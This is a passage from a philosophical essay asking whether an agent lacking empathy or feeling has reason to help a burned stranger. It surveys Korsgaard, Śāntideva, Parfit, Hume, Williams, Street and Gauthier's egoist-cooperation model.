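The American philosopher R. Jay Wallace defends a more cautious kind of publicity. According to *An Explanation of the Essential Publicity of Practical Reasons* (Ayars, 2024), he holds that if something gives you a reason to act, it also gives everyone else a reason not to interfere. I may have no reason to help Nagel's climber up Kilimanjaro, but I have some reason not to hide his boots. Wallace observes that the two reasons vary together in strength. You have a stronger reason to buy a house than a coffee, so I have a stronger reason not to stop you from buying the house. He thinks the best explanation is that your reason extends to me. He takes this to be part of our best understanding of what people have reason to do, whereas Korsgaard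 claims that it follows from the very idea of a reason.

An egoist can therefore reject Wallace's view without being confused about what a reason is. Ayars accepts that the egoist doesn't *seem* confused, but she tries to show that he is committed to publicity anyway. On her theory, judging that Aisha should climb Kilimanjaro is a kind of decision, made on her behalf, that she climb it. Someone who has decided this is under rational pressure not to decide to stop her. The explanation is neat, but the football defender is a problem for it. He judges that the striker's teammate should pass but runs to prevent it, and he doesn't seem to be going back on any decision.

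The conference paper explains Wallace's pattern by a shared intention to respect one another's projects, which each of us has because the others do. That would explain why we seem to have less reason to respect the projects of someone who doesn't respect anyone else's. But if this is right, an agent that has never shared the intention has no such reason, and infants and animals cannot share it.

In any case, Wallace's principle would give the agent in the kitchen only a limited reason. The stranger has a strong reason to get to the cold tap, so the agent has a strong reason not to stand in front of it, but the principle doesn't yet give the agent a reason to fetch ice.

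### Why care about being an agent?

Gewirth and Korsgaard both tell the agent what it must accept because it is an agent. In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), David Enoch asked why it should care. He imagined a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without the aim or commitment that is supposed to come with agency. One candidate for that aim comes from Korsgaard's later work, where, according to *Morality, Agency, and Other People* (2018), she holds that whenever we act, we are trying to make ourselves into unified agents. The shmagent can admit that it isn't trying to do this, and that its movements therefore don't count as "actions". Similarly, someone who moves chess pieces with no interest in checkmate may not be playing chess, but this is a criticism only if he had some reason to play.

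In *Transcendental Arguments for a Categorical Imperative as Arguments from Agential Self-Understanding*, Beyleveld answers that nobody can take up the shmagent's position. For Gewirth, an agent is anything that voluntarily pursues purposes it has chosen. A shmagent does this too, so it is an agent that has rejected what agents ought to accept, and it can't excuse itself by claiming not to be an agent.

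This seems right about Gewirth, who needs only a very thin notion of agency. But being unable to stop doing something doesn't by itself give you a reason to do it well. A man who compulsively counts lampposts has no reason to worry that he missed one, even though counting has its own standard of correctness. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* suggests a better reply, that agency could give agents reasons even if they had no reason to be agents. Parenthood seems to work like this, since a woman may have had no good reason to have a child and still have good reason to feed him. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also argues that philosophers have overestimated Enoch's objection, because both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's standards comes from.

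But the parent's reasons come from her child's needs, not from the definition of a parent. If the stranger's burn gives the agent a reason in a similar way, that reason comes from something about the stranger.

### Agents without feeling, and sufferers who are not agents

If Gewirth's argument works at all, it applies to an agent without empathy. It also applies to an affectless agent, if something can have purposes without feeling anything. Beyleveld might disagree, because he says Gewirthians regard hope and fear about ultimate questions as the essence of being an agent, and an affectless agent has neither. The same difficulty arises for a non-conscious agent, though such an agent might fit the bare definition of an agent as something that pursues chosen purposes. Korsgaard's argument starts from the reflective structure of human consciousness, so it would need some reworking to apply to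 a non-conscious agent.

If a non-conscious agent did qualify, Gewirth's argument would have the strange result that the agent had rights to freedom and well-being but a newborn, who doesn't yet act for reasons, did not. Gewirth responded by adding that beings have these rights in proportion to how close they are to full agency. Beyleveld and Shaun Pattinson have instead proposed that, since nobody can be certain which beings are agents, we should take precautions against wronging those that might be.

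Kant's own argument against cruelty to animals fails for an agent without compassion. He thought such cruelty was wrong because it dulls our compassion, which makes us treat people worse, but this agent has no compassion to dull.

Korsgaard argues that human beings depend on their animal nature and must value it to value anything. She says that an animal's cry, like a person's words, is not mere noise, and that it means there is a reason to change the animal's condition. The same is presumably true of a baby's cry. But a rabbit in pain often stays silent and still, and it would be odd if its silence left the agent free to ignore its pain. Korsgaard might reply that stillness also expresses pain, and that an observant agent could learn to read it.

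Her account of pain would help the affectless agent if it were true. She argues that pain is painful because we have an urge to fight the sensation, not simply because of how it feels. This is why lying down or taking a tranquillizer can help even though the sensation stays the same. On this view, pain is an animal's perception that it has a reason to change its condition. An affectless agent could then grasp what matters about a stranger's burn by seeing how hard the stranger fights it. But people also fight sensations that don't hurt, as a tired driver fights sleepiness. Something about how pain feels seems to be needed to distinguish the stranger's struggle from the driver's.

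### Suffering without an owner

The Indian Buddhist monk Śāntideva, who wrote in about the eighth century, offered an argument that applies directly to anything that suffers. It appears in the eighth chapter of his *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, a guide for those who have vowed to free all beings from suffering. Verses 101 to 103 can be set out in four steps:

1. A queue is nothing over and above the people standing in it, and an army is nothing over and above its soldiers.
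2. A person is likewise only a series of experiences and a collection of physical and mental parts. There is no further thing that has the experiences.
3. So no suffering belongs to anyone. If we should prevent any of it, that can only be because it is suffering, and not because of whose it is.
4. We should therefore prevent all of it or none of it. Nobody disputes that suffering should be prevented, so we should prevent all of it.

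A few verses earlier, Śāntideva considers the objection that each person should look after his own pain. He answers that a pain in the foot isn't the hand's pain, yet the hand protects the foot. Similarly, an egoist who burns his right hand will use his left to hold ice on it, and Śāntideva asks why this kind of help should stop at his own body.

His last step assumes that suffering is bad. A reader who wants to avoid helping the stranger could choose to prevent no suffering at all, even their own, but a non-empathic agent with a burned hand will find this hard to accept.

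Paul Williams raised a deeper objection, a dilemma, in *Altruism and Reality* (1998). If Śāntideva means only that there is no permanent soul, then ordinary people still exist, each with pains of their own, and nothing stops them from looking after their own first. If he means that ordinary people don't exist either, then there is nobody to give or receive help, and it is hard to understand what a pain would be if nobody was in pain. Williams concluded that the argument would destroy the path it was meant to support.

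Mark Siderits replied in 2000 that Śāntideva can treat the person as a useful convention. We group pains into lives, and give each person charge of one life, because this usually reduces suffering. A hospital does something similar when it assigns six patients to each nurse. Each nurse has good reason to attend to her own patients, but being on her list doesn't make their pain worse, and she should help if a patient from another list collapses beside her. On this view, the agent normally cools its own hand because it is best placed to do so, but that reason no longer applies when the stranger is standing next to it with a worse burn.

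This answers the first half of the dilemma better than the second. The list of patients is arbitrary, but the boundary between two streams of experience may not be arbitrary in the same way. My burn hurts in this stream and yours doesn't, and an egoist may think that this difference is enough, whether or not anything owns the stream. Both the egoist and Śāntideva need to argue for their view of whether the difference should matter.

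Maroufkhani (2017), in *Selfhood and the Metaphysics of Altruism*, likewise finds the argument "logically unconvincing". He prefers to enlarge the self. Drawing on the Kashmiri philosopher Abhinavagupta, he thinks each of us can identify with subjectivity as such and act for a "we-self". This avoids unowned pains, but if the agent helps the stranger because she is in some sense part of itself, it is hard to see how the agent values her for her own sake. Maroufkhani would say that we are both individuals and one another, but an indifferent agent would need strong grounds for believing that.

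### Parfit and the weakening of self-concern

Derek Parfit reached a similar view of persons without relying on Buddhism, although he noted the resemblance. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argues that a person's existence just consists in the existence of a brain and body and a series of connected physical and mental events, and that there is no deep further fact about whether someone in the future will be me.

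In one of Parfit's thought experiments, surgeons transplant each half of my brain into a different body, and both people wake up with my memories and character. They can't both be me, since they are two people and I am one. It would be arbitrary to say that only one of them is. So it seems neither is me. Yet if only one half had survived the operation, I would have survived with it, and a double success can hardly be as bad as death. Parfit concludes that what matters in survival is psychological connection rather than identity. This connection, which includes memory and the persistence of intentions and character, comes in degrees.

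Parfit found the conclusion liberating. He had thought of his life as a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and when he changed his mind the walls disappeared. He cared less about the rest of his own life and more about the lives of others.

It isn't clear that the second change follows from the first. Suppose an agent gives its own pain next year a weight of 100 and a stranger's pain a weight of 0. Parfit then persuades it that its link to its future self is only half as deep as it had thought. It could reasonably reduce the 100 to 50, but the 0 would stay the same. Parfit himself allowed that people might defensibly conclude that they have no special reason to care about their own futures, which would make them less egoistic but no more altruistic.

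The philosopher Mark Johnston questions even the first change. People cared about themselves and their friends long before anyone had a theory of personal identity, and he doubts that this concern ever rested on a belief in a deep further fact. A bizarre operation might show where we could reasonably extend our concern, without showing that identity doesn't matter in ordinary life.

Parfit's argument also bears more on the future than on the present. An agent whose hand is burning now doesn't need a view about whether it will be the same person next year to want to relieve the pain. It could stop saving for old age and still cool its own hand under the tap while ignoring a stranger's burning hand. Answering this kind of egoist requires something like Śāntideva's more radical claim that even present pain has no owner.

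A reason to relieve suffering as such covers newborns and rabbits without further argument, unlike Gewirth's rights. It is harder to establish for agents that can't suffer. A non-empathic agent can confirm from its own burns that suffering is worth preventing. Affectless and non-conscious agents have no suffering of their own to favour, so they lose nothing if Śāntideva and Parfit are right about the self. But they could agree that the stranger's pain belongs to nobody in particular and still ask what is wrong with pain. They would learn at most what everyone else thinks from Śāntideva's reply that nobody disputes that pain is bad.

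## The view that reasons depend on what an agent already cares about

An agent that has never suffered could deny, without contradicting itself, that suffering should be prevented. David Hume and his followers think an argument could give such an agent a reason to relieve suffering only by appealing to something the agent already cared about. They think reason alone can't make an agent care about other people if it doesn't already.

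### How Hume thought feelings spread

Hume didn't think that most people are like this. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he explains sympathy as a process that turns the idea of a feeling into the feeling itself. He divides the contents of the mind into impressions, such as sensations and emotions, and ideas, which are fainter copies of impressions. When the stranger in the kitchen burns her hand, an ordinary onlooker goes through these steps:

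1. He hears her cry and sees her face, and from these effects he forms an idea of their cause, her pain.
2. He is always vividly aware of himself, and she is related to him. She is standing close by, she is human, and she may be a friend.
3. These relations carry some of the vividness of his self-awareness over to his idea of her pain.
4. An idea differs from an impression only in how vivid it is. Once the idea of her pain is vivid enough, it becomes a pain of his own.

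This explains why we usually feel more for people who are near us or like us. It also shows where the non-empathic agent differs from other onlookers. The agent completes the first step, cognitive empathy, but its idea of her pain remains an idea. The affectless agent may not even form that idea, since Hume held that simple ideas copy earlier impressions and this agent has never had an impression of pain.

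Hume's friend Adam Smith gave imagination a larger role in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). On his account, we imagine ourselves in the other person's situation and feel something of what we would feel there, which is why we can pity a man who has lost his reason and is laughing. But Smith doubted that sympathy was strong enough to make people behave decently. He imagined a humane European who would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow, but would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China. The same man would be horrified at the thought of sacrificing all those people to save his finger. Smith attributes this to "reason, principle, conscience", through which the man recognises that he is only one of the multitude. This resembles Nagel's view, except that Smith thought we listen to conscience out of a love of what is honourable, and an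 agent might not share that love.

Arthur Schopenhauer thought that moral worth depends entirely on compassion. In his view, only pleasure and suffering can move the will, so a moral act is one in which someone else's suffering moves the agent directly, as the agent's own would. Schmid (2010), in *Philosophical Egoism*, quotes his admission that this process is "most puzzling, and indeed mysterious", because it blurs the distinction between persons. Schopenhauer also thought that people can store up compassion in the form of principles and act on these when they feel none, as a tired nurse could. This would not help an agent that has never felt compassion, because it would have none to store.

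### Reason as the slave of the passions

Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". In his view, we use reason to learn what is true and what causes what. An agent can use it to learn that the pan is hot and that ice relieves burns, but reason can't make the agent want the stranger's hand to stop hurting. Hume thought we can call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief, as when someone fears a ghost, or when it leads us to choose means that won't work. He therefore held that preferring the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger is not contrary to reason.

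The claim does not support selfishness over concern for others. Hume adds that it is equally reasonable to choose one's own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest unease. An egoist who says that looking after himself is the only rational policy makes the same mistake as a moralist who says that helping others is.

Nagel tried to resist this account of motivation in *The Possibility of Altruism*. He granted that anyone who warns the stranger in order to spare her a burn must want to spare her, but he thought this might be trivially true. The agent may be moved by the thought that a warning would help her, and saying that the agent "wants" to help may just be another way of saying so. Pigden replies in *A Niggle at Nagel* that this shows at most that one rather silly argument for Hume's view fails. It doesn't show that beliefs can move people without a separate desire. If a man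 died of poisoning, it follows trivially that there was poison in him, but the poison still killed him. Likewise, a desire may help cause an action even if its presence follows trivially from the action.

Pigden imagines a rational mantis from Mars with a taste for human brains. She knows that it is wrong to eat Pigden's brain, but on Hume's view this knowledge may not motivate her to refrain. Nagel's followers can answer that she isn't fully rational, since the knowledge would motivate a rational being. Pigden thinks this wins the argument too easily, by defining "rational" to suit the conclusion. He has a point, because a mantis who reasons flawlessly about everything else would learn nothing about her error from the definition.

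### Williams's argument that all reasons are internal

Hume's claim is about what moves people. Someone could accept it and still say that the agent has a reason to fetch ice, although nothing in the agent responds to that reason. Bernard Williams argued against the idea that people have such reasons in his 1979 paper *Internal and External Reasons*.

Williams thought that what someone has reason to do depends on what he could come to want by deliberating soundly, without false beliefs, from his existing motivations. A man who wants a gin and tonic may believe that a bottle of petrol contains gin. He has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, even though he wants to. Existing motivations include loyalties, projects, values and patterns of emotional response as well as desires. Deliberation can involve imagination as well as finding means to ends. Someone who wants an enjoyable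 evening may have to imagine several evenings before discovering what he wants to do.

The argument against external reasons goes roughly as follows:

1. If there is a reason for someone to do something, it must be possible for him to do it for that reason. The reason would then help to explain his action.
2. Nothing can explain what he does intentionally unless it connects with something that motivates him.
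3. An external reason is supposed to hold whatever his motivations are, so its holding can't by itself explain anything he does.
4. Perhaps he would be motivated if he came to believe that he had the reason. But threats or hypnosis might also produce that belief. A defender of external reasons has to say that he would acquire the motivation by deliberating correctly.
5. Deliberation has to start from motivations he already has. If he can reach the new motivation from those, the reason was internal all along. If he can't, there is no reason.

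Williams later gave the example of a man who treats his wife badly and, when told he has a reason to be nicer to her, honestly answers that he doesn't care. Williams thought we could call the man cruel, selfish or brutal and wish he were different, but we could not truthfully say he has a reason to change if none of his existing motivations would lead him to change.

Korsgaard pointed out in 1986 that this argument doesn't rule out reasons that apply to everyone. If, as Kant thought, reasoning well could by itself lead any rational agent to care about others, whatever it cared about at first, then every rational agent would have an internal reason to help. Step 5 assumes that there is no such route from reasoning to concern for others. Williams's argument does imply that an indifferent agent has a reason to help only if there is one, and none of the arguments from solipsism, agency and the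 self establishes a route that the agent must follow.

John McDowell rejected step 4 instead. He thought a person might come to see a reason through something more like conversion than deliberation, much as a listener might come to enjoy music that nobody could have argued her into enjoying. She now hears what was there before, so it seems wrong to say that it wasn't worth hearing until she changed. This may help with people who could be converted, but it is harder to apply to an agent that lacks the capacity to respond, since it would make little sense to tell such an agent that it has a reason.

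### A perfectly coherent Caligula

The philosopher Allan Gibbard tested theories of this kind by imagining a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants other people to suffer as much as possible. He has no false beliefs, he knows what each torture does to its victim, and none of his desires conflict. No amount of deliberation changes what he wants. If reasons depend on what an agent cares about, he has no reason to stop torturing people and a very good reason to continue.

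Some philosophers deny that such a person is possible, because they think that nobody who fully understood suffering could enjoy causing it. Sharon Street, a leading defender of the Humean view, accepts the case and its consequence. Her *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) argues that the consequence is less shocking once we see how strange this Caligula would have to be. Cruel human beings usually care about other things that their cruelty damages, such as friendship or their own good name, so they may well have reasons to stop. The rest of us also have excellent reasons to lock Caligula up, but on her view we can't show that he has made a mistake.

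We can criticise Caligula without claiming that he reasons badly. Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, follows G. E. Moore in holding that someone can be wrong about morality without being ignorant of the facts, misunderstanding the concepts or failing in logic. Gibbard treats judgements about what one ought to do as something like plans. When we judge that Caligula ought to stop, we are in effect planning not to torture anyone if we were in his place. We therefore disagree with him about what he ought to do, and needn't grant that his desires justify him. But our plan gives him nothing new to reason from, because he already knows that we would act differently.

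Street also used characters like Caligula to argue against the belief in external reasons. In *Objectivity and Truth: You'd Better Rethink It* (2016), she asks us to suppose that some things matter whatever anyone cares about. Caligula would be hopeless at finding out what they were, and so would an equally coherent person who cared only about counting blades of grass, though both reason as well as we do. Unless we can show, without relying on our own values, that we are better placed than they are to find out what matters, believing we have found the truth is like believing we have won a lottery.

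A lottery is a bad comparison if some values deserve a higher initial probability than others. Nobody has to give "only counting grass matters" the same initial probability as "pain is bad", just as the agent in the kitchen doesn't have to treat unfeeling duplicates as being as likely as people. This seems a reasonable defence of our confidence, but it gives us no argument to use on Caligula, because he can give torture a high initial probability of being good and defend his confidence in the same way.

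### Parfit's reply from agony

According to Sobel (2005), in *Pain for Objectivists*, subjectivism about reasons is the view that only an agent's contingent concerns ultimately ground its reasons for acting. Derek Parfit thought that this view gives the wrong answer even about an agent's own pain. In *On What Matters* (2011), he imagines knowing that some future event will put him in agony. He has thought about it as carefully as anyone could, and he still has no desire to avoid it. Parfit argues:

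1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony.
2. Someone could lack any present desire that avoiding it would serve, even after ideal deliberation.
3. If reasons depend on present desires, that person has no reason now to avoid it.
4. So reasons don't all depend on present desires.

The person will want the agony to stop once it starts, since part of what makes it agony is how intensely he dislikes it. But that desire is in the future, and Parfit is arguing against the view that only present desires give an agent reasons, including those the agent would have now after deliberating. People who have no present desire to avoid future agony need not be bizarre. The narrator of *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring* is a careless young person who knows that a fall could mean terrible pain and a lifetime in a wheelchair, and "couldn't care less".

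The objection is awkward for Humeans because they can't dismiss it as moralizing. Few of them want to say that some people have no reason to avoid being burned alive next week, even though many are content to say that some people have no reason to be moral.

Michael Smith, in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, argues that Parfit's criticisms of subjectivism go wrong. In an earlier article, he discussed another of Parfit's characters, a man who cares about his pain on every day except future Tuesdays. Smith thought this man's desires were less coherent and unified than other people's, and that ideal deliberation would therefore correct them. Parfit answered that the man's distinction is arbitrary only if the day of the week gives him no reason to care less about a pain. Subjectivists aren't entitled to make that claim, because it is about which things are worth caring about.

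The details of the case also matter. As *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains, Street considered a version in which the man's preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he bitterly regrets having scheduled an operation for that day. His earlier selves will plot to make the Tuesday self suffer if that spares them pain, so he looks less like one irrational man than like several people with opposed interests.

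Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, offers subjectivists a more direct reply. They can accept his Reasons Transfer Principle, which holds that if someone will later have a reason to get something, he has a reason now to help bring it about. The careless climber will have a reason to want an unbroken back, so he has a reason now to use a rope. Parfit would call this a departure from subjectivism. Sobel answers that the principle doesn't determine what is worth wanting in the first place, and that subjectivists have always needed some rules of good deliberation that don't depend on the agent's approval. He thinks they should keep the view even if it can no longer be called subjectivism.

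This is a good answer to the argument about agony, but it brings back Nagel's comparison between time and persons. The young climber doesn't share his older self's concerns, yet they give him a reason, so it is unclear why a stranger's concerns shouldn't do the same. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argued that a theory is open to attack from both sides if it lets reasons carry over between times but never between persons. Sobel says that his principle serves the agent's own concerns, whatever they turn out to be, while a duty to help people in distress may not. An agent that thinks it matters whose concerns they are can accept that distinction, and the agony argument doesn't show that the agent is wrong.

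Parfit's argument therefore makes it hard to believe that only present wants give reasons, but it gives the non-empathic agent a reason only for prudence. It doesn't give the affectless agent even that, because an agent that will never be in agony has no future dislike of pain to take into account.

### Having others' good among one's aims

The Humean view leaves more room for an agent without empathy to value others than the case of Caligula suggests. It makes an agent's reasons depend on what it cares about, however it came to care. If an agent without empathy wants the stranger to be free of pain, it has a reason to fetch ice, even if it feels nothing when she cries out. It might want this because of its upbringing, a promise or years of habit. John Stuart Mill pointed out that people often start by wanting money for what it buys and end up wanting it for itself. An agent might likewise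 start looking after a housemate because it needs her share of the rent, and still want her to be well after she has moved out.

Hume also does not require such an aim to be felt intensely. He thought that some passions are so calm that we know them more by their effects than by how they feel, and he listed benevolence and kindness to children among them. On the Humean view, an agent with such an aim would have reason to act on it, but whether an agent could acquire or keep the aim without any feeling is a question about psychology.

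An agent can act on its own desire without serving itself, because what it desires may be someone else's good. Schmid credits the American philosopher Joel Feinberg with clearing up, in 1958, the confusion between acting on one's own desire and serving oneself. For example, a woman who leaves money to a school that will open after her death acts on her own desire but cannot expect to enjoy its fulfilment.

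Schmid thinks that people sometimes act for others even without such a desire. When someone moves along a park bench to make room, he may be responding directly to the other person's wish to sit down, with no wish of his own that she should be comfortable. Only the intention to move has to be his. On Schmid's account, empathy makes him aware of her wish as he is ordinarily aware of his own. Cognitive empathy seems to be enough in this example, since anyone can see that a person standing in front of a bench with heavy bags would like to sit. But people don't act on every wish they notice. The same man wouldn't hand his wallet to a pickpocket who obviously wanted it. Something about him has to explain the difference, and a Humean will say it is what he cares about.

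Another worry is that the view wrongly explains why helping is worthwhile. The agent would be fetching ice because it wants the stranger to feel better, when the proper reason is that she is in pain. Humeans can reply that people usually act on a desire without thinking about it. Someone who loves her brother thinks about his illness when she visits him in hospital, not about her love. The agent could likewise act on the thought "she's hurt" and value the stranger for her own sake. But if the agent lost its aim, it would also lose its reason to help, even though the stranger's hand would hurt just as much.

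### Whether an egoist should cooperate

Hobbes and many later philosophers have thought that self-interest would lead even an agent that cares only about itself to treat others decently. The philosopher David Gauthier developed this idea carefully in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which assumes that people don't care about one another's interests.

Imagine that the agent and someone it will never deal with again agree to swap books by post. Each can send a book or keep it. The payoffs to the agent are:

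| | The other person sends | The other person keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent sends** | 2/3 (both cooperate) | 0 (the agent is exploited) |
| **The agent keeps** | 1 (the agent exploits) | 1/3 (neither cooperates) |

Whatever the other person does, the agent does better by keeping its book. The same goes for the other person, so if both reason like this, they end up with 1/3 each when they could have had 2/3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

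Gauthier compares two ways of choosing. A *straightforward maximiser* always chooses whatever gives it the highest payoff, given what others do, so it keeps the book. A *constrained maximiser* keeps agreements with people it expects to keep them too, and otherwise acts like a straightforward maximiser. Neither cares about the other party. *Two Gauthiers?*, by MacIntosh, outlines Gauthier's argument that acquiring the constrained disposition is rational because it has the highest payoff one can get in practice, and that acting on the disposition is rational once one has it.

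Whether constrained maximisation has the highest payoff depends on how well people can read one another. If nobody could tell who was trustworthy, exploiters would always do better. Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, explains that Gauthier assumed people are "translucent", meaning that others can guess their dispositions, but not with certainty. The central point, as Koons (1994) puts it, is that under this assumption people are more likely to pass for constrained maximisers if they really are.

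Let $r$ be the share of constrained maximisers, or cooperators, in the population. Let $p$ be the chance that two cooperators recognise each other and cooperate, and $q$ the chance that a cooperator who meets a straightforward maximiser fails to recognise it and is exploited. Without any cooperation or exploitation, everyone gets a payoff of 1/3.

A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability $r$, and with probability $p$ they gain an extra 1/3 each. It meets a straightforward maximiser with probability $1-r$, and with probability $q$ it loses its 1/3. Its expected payoff is

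$$U_C = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}pr - \tfrac{1}{3}q(1-r).$$

A straightforward maximiser meets a cooperator with probability $r$. With probability $q$ it gets away with exploiting the cooperator, and so gains an extra 2/3:

$$U_S = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}qr.$$

Cooperation pays when $U_C > U_S$. Subtracting 1/3 from both sides and multiplying by 3 gives

$$pr - q(1-r) > 2qr,$$

which simplifies to $pr > q(1+r)$, or

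$$\frac{p}{q} > \frac{r+1}{r}.$$

If half the population are cooperators, they do better on average than exploiters only if their chance of recognising one another ($p$) is more than three times their chance of being exploited when they meet an exploiter ($q$). Suppose $p$ is 80%. If $q$ is 20%, the ratio is 4, so cooperators average about 0.43 and exploiters 0.40. If $q$ rises to 40%, the ratio falls to 2, so cooperators average 0.40 and exploiters about 0.47.

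| Share of cooperators ($r$) | $p/q$ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 90% | about 2.1 |

Cooperation is easier to justify when there are more cooperators, but the required ratio never falls below 2, because an agent gains twice as much by exploiting someone as by cooperating with them. An agent among cheats may have no self-interested reason to be honest, even if it can spot the few honest people fairly well.

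Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves the calculation by allowing for accidental exploitation, but argues that it still doesn't show constrained maximisation to be a rational strategic choice. The calculation fits one agent joining a population of people who simply follow rules. If everyone is choosing a disposition, the share of cooperators depends on their choices, so no one can treat it as fixed when deciding.

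MacIntosh's second step is also open to doubt. Suppose the other person's book has already arrived and nobody will ever find out whether the agent sends its own. The agent may have secured the deal by being disposed to send its book, but sending it now is a pure loss. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that a robber's threats won't work on him. He was rational to take the drug, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. Gauthier needs a reason to think that keeping a promise at a loss is different.

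### The knave and the creatures that cannot hit back

Hume had described a person who would be hard for Gauthier to persuade. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), a "sensible knave" agrees that honesty is usually the best policy and generally follows it, but takes advantage of all the exceptions. He steals only when he is sure to get away with it and the theft will not seriously damage the society he depends on.

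Gauthier would answer that a knave's character tends to show. But his formula uses the same $q$ for everyone, and an agent with excellent cognitive empathy might be unusually good at deceiving people. Suppose half the population are cooperators and $p$ is 80%. The agent is rarely deceived, so cheats would exploit it in only 10% of their meetings if it cooperated, but it could exploit half the cooperators it met if it cheated. It would then average 0.45 by cooperating and 0.50 by cheating, so its skill at working out what others feel would give it less reason to be honest with them.

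Hume conceded that if the knave's heart didn't rebel against his plan, it would be difficult to find an argument that satisfied him. His answer was that honest people value peace of mind and a clear conscience above money, and that knaves tend to overreach and get caught. Fear of getting caught may make an agent cautious, but Hume's best reply, the appeal to peace of mind and conscience, is no use to an agent that has no such feelings about cheating.

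Self-interest gives an agent more reason to treat others fairly when people are unequal but still need each other. Chiotis describes Gauthier's story of a society in which masters offer to free their slaves, which would save the masters the effort and expense of keeping them down. The slaves have every reason to accept, since the offer improves their position, but once free they have no reason to keep to terms that still favour their former masters. Masters who want a lasting agreement therefore have to start from a fair position, one in which nobody has gained by making others worse off. An egoist could follow this reasoning and treat people much better than it had planned to.

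This argument works because the freed slaves can refuse to cooperate. Hume imagined rational creatures living among us that were so much weaker in body and mind that they could never make us feel the effects of their resentment. He thought we would owe them gentle treatment out of humanity, but justice would not restrain us. By "humanity" he meant a feeling for others, which an agent without empathy doesn't have. Such an agent has no reason to be gentle unless the creatures' good is among its aims for some other reason, or someone who can retaliate cares about them. A baby has parents who would punish cruelty, and it will grow up. An orphan with an incurable illness may have neither protection. Gauthier accepted that animals and some severely disabled people fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage.

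Even when the other person is powerful, this kind of reason doesn't amount to valuing her for her own sake. An egoist loses its reason to fetch the stranger ice if it learns that she is leaving the country for good in the morning and will speak to nobody before she goes.

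## The view that understanding suffering requires feeling

Some philosophers think that anyone who enjoys suffering, or is indifferent to it, lacks some knowledge of what suffering is, and that he could get this knowledge only by feeling something himself. They therefore reject what even Humeans usually grant, that a coherent Caligula knows exactly what he is doing to his victims. If they are right, the affectless agent in the kitchen lacks this knowledge too and can't get it by careful reasoning.

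### Mary and the first pain

The view draws on Frank Jackson's 1982 story about Mary, a neuroscientist confined to a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about what happens when people look at a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she would still learn something when she came out and saw colours for the first time. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical.

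Many philosophers reject Jackson's conclusion. *Can Neuroscientists Test a New Physicalist Mind/Body View* objects that his argument assumes knowing what an experience is like isn't a kind of physical knowledge. David Lewis thought that Mary gains no new facts, only abilities, such as recognizing and imagining red. But the argument about suffering needs only the weaker claim that thinking harder in her room couldn't have given Mary what she gains when she sees red.

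Another interpretation of Mary's case would be a bigger problem for this view. According to *Types of Consciousness*, Mary's discovery seems so significant because what she gains is mainly of emotional and aesthetic value. Someone who has never been moved by music is missing something good, but she needn't be ignorant of any fact about the music. If a first pain were like that, an agent that had never felt pain would have missed an experience without being ignorant of anything.

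Kahane (2010), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, argues that a person's first pain gives them new knowledge. A woman who has never felt pain might have read everything about burns, and know that people avoid them and call them awful. Kahane thinks that if she then picked up a hot pan, she would gain new *normative* knowledge, which is knowledge about reasons. It is natural to say that she would now see why people avoid hot pans, and that they are right to.

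Kahane uses the case against the view that all reasons are internal. He seems to think that before the burn, the woman could have known everything about her motivations, including that she would want the pain to stop. If her reasons depended only on her motivations, it is hard to see what the burn could have taught her about her reasons. An internalist can answer that she hadn't learned from any description how much she would hate the pain. Bernard Williams gave imagination a part in deliberation, and before the burn she had no experience to draw on in imagining one. This reply seems fair, but an internalist who gives it accepts that she couldn't have learned what the burn taught her by reasoning from what she already knew.

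On this view, understanding suffering takes more than feeling a sensation. People with a rare brain disorder called pain asymbolia seem to feel the sensation of pain without disliking it. Another patient with brain damage reported the reverse, a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder that he wanted to avoid but couldn't otherwise describe. Kahane, in *Pain, Dislike, and Experience*, treats the sensation as neutral in itself. On his view, suffering is the state of having the sensation and disliking it, and it is bad because of how that whole state feels. He finds it inconceivable that someone could have exactly the same total experience as a person in agony and enjoy it. An affectless agent that felt only the sensation would therefore learn no more about why burns are bad than Mary would learn about red by seeing a new shade of grey.

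### Why nobody can welcome suffering as such

The woman with the burned hand has learned that her own pain is bad. An egoist could accept the same lesson and still ask what it has to do with anyone else's pain. Gularte (2023), in *Suffering is bad*, tries to answer him. He claims that even a sadist who fully understood that someone was suffering could only be against it. The first half of his argument concerns one's own suffering:

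1. Any experience of suffering, taken as a whole, is emotionally unpleasant to some particular degree.
2. Valuing something involves being disposed to feel positively about it, at least in some circumstances. Being against it involves a disposition to feel negatively, and being neutral a disposition to feel neutral.
3. To value something *as such* is to value it for what it is. Since suffering is essentially something felt, I could find out whether I value mine as such only by attending to it while I feel it.
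4. If I then began to like it, or to feel calm about it, my experience as a whole would become less unpleasant. It would no longer be the suffering I had set out to evaluate.
5. If I am against it, nothing has to change, because suffering already includes a dislike of itself.
6. So the only attitude I can take to my suffering as such is to be against it.

Gularte grants that some people enjoy pain, but he thinks that the more someone enjoys it, the less she suffers. He also grants that a patient might welcome a miserable hour of physiotherapy as a sign of progress, since the patient values the hour for what it brings.

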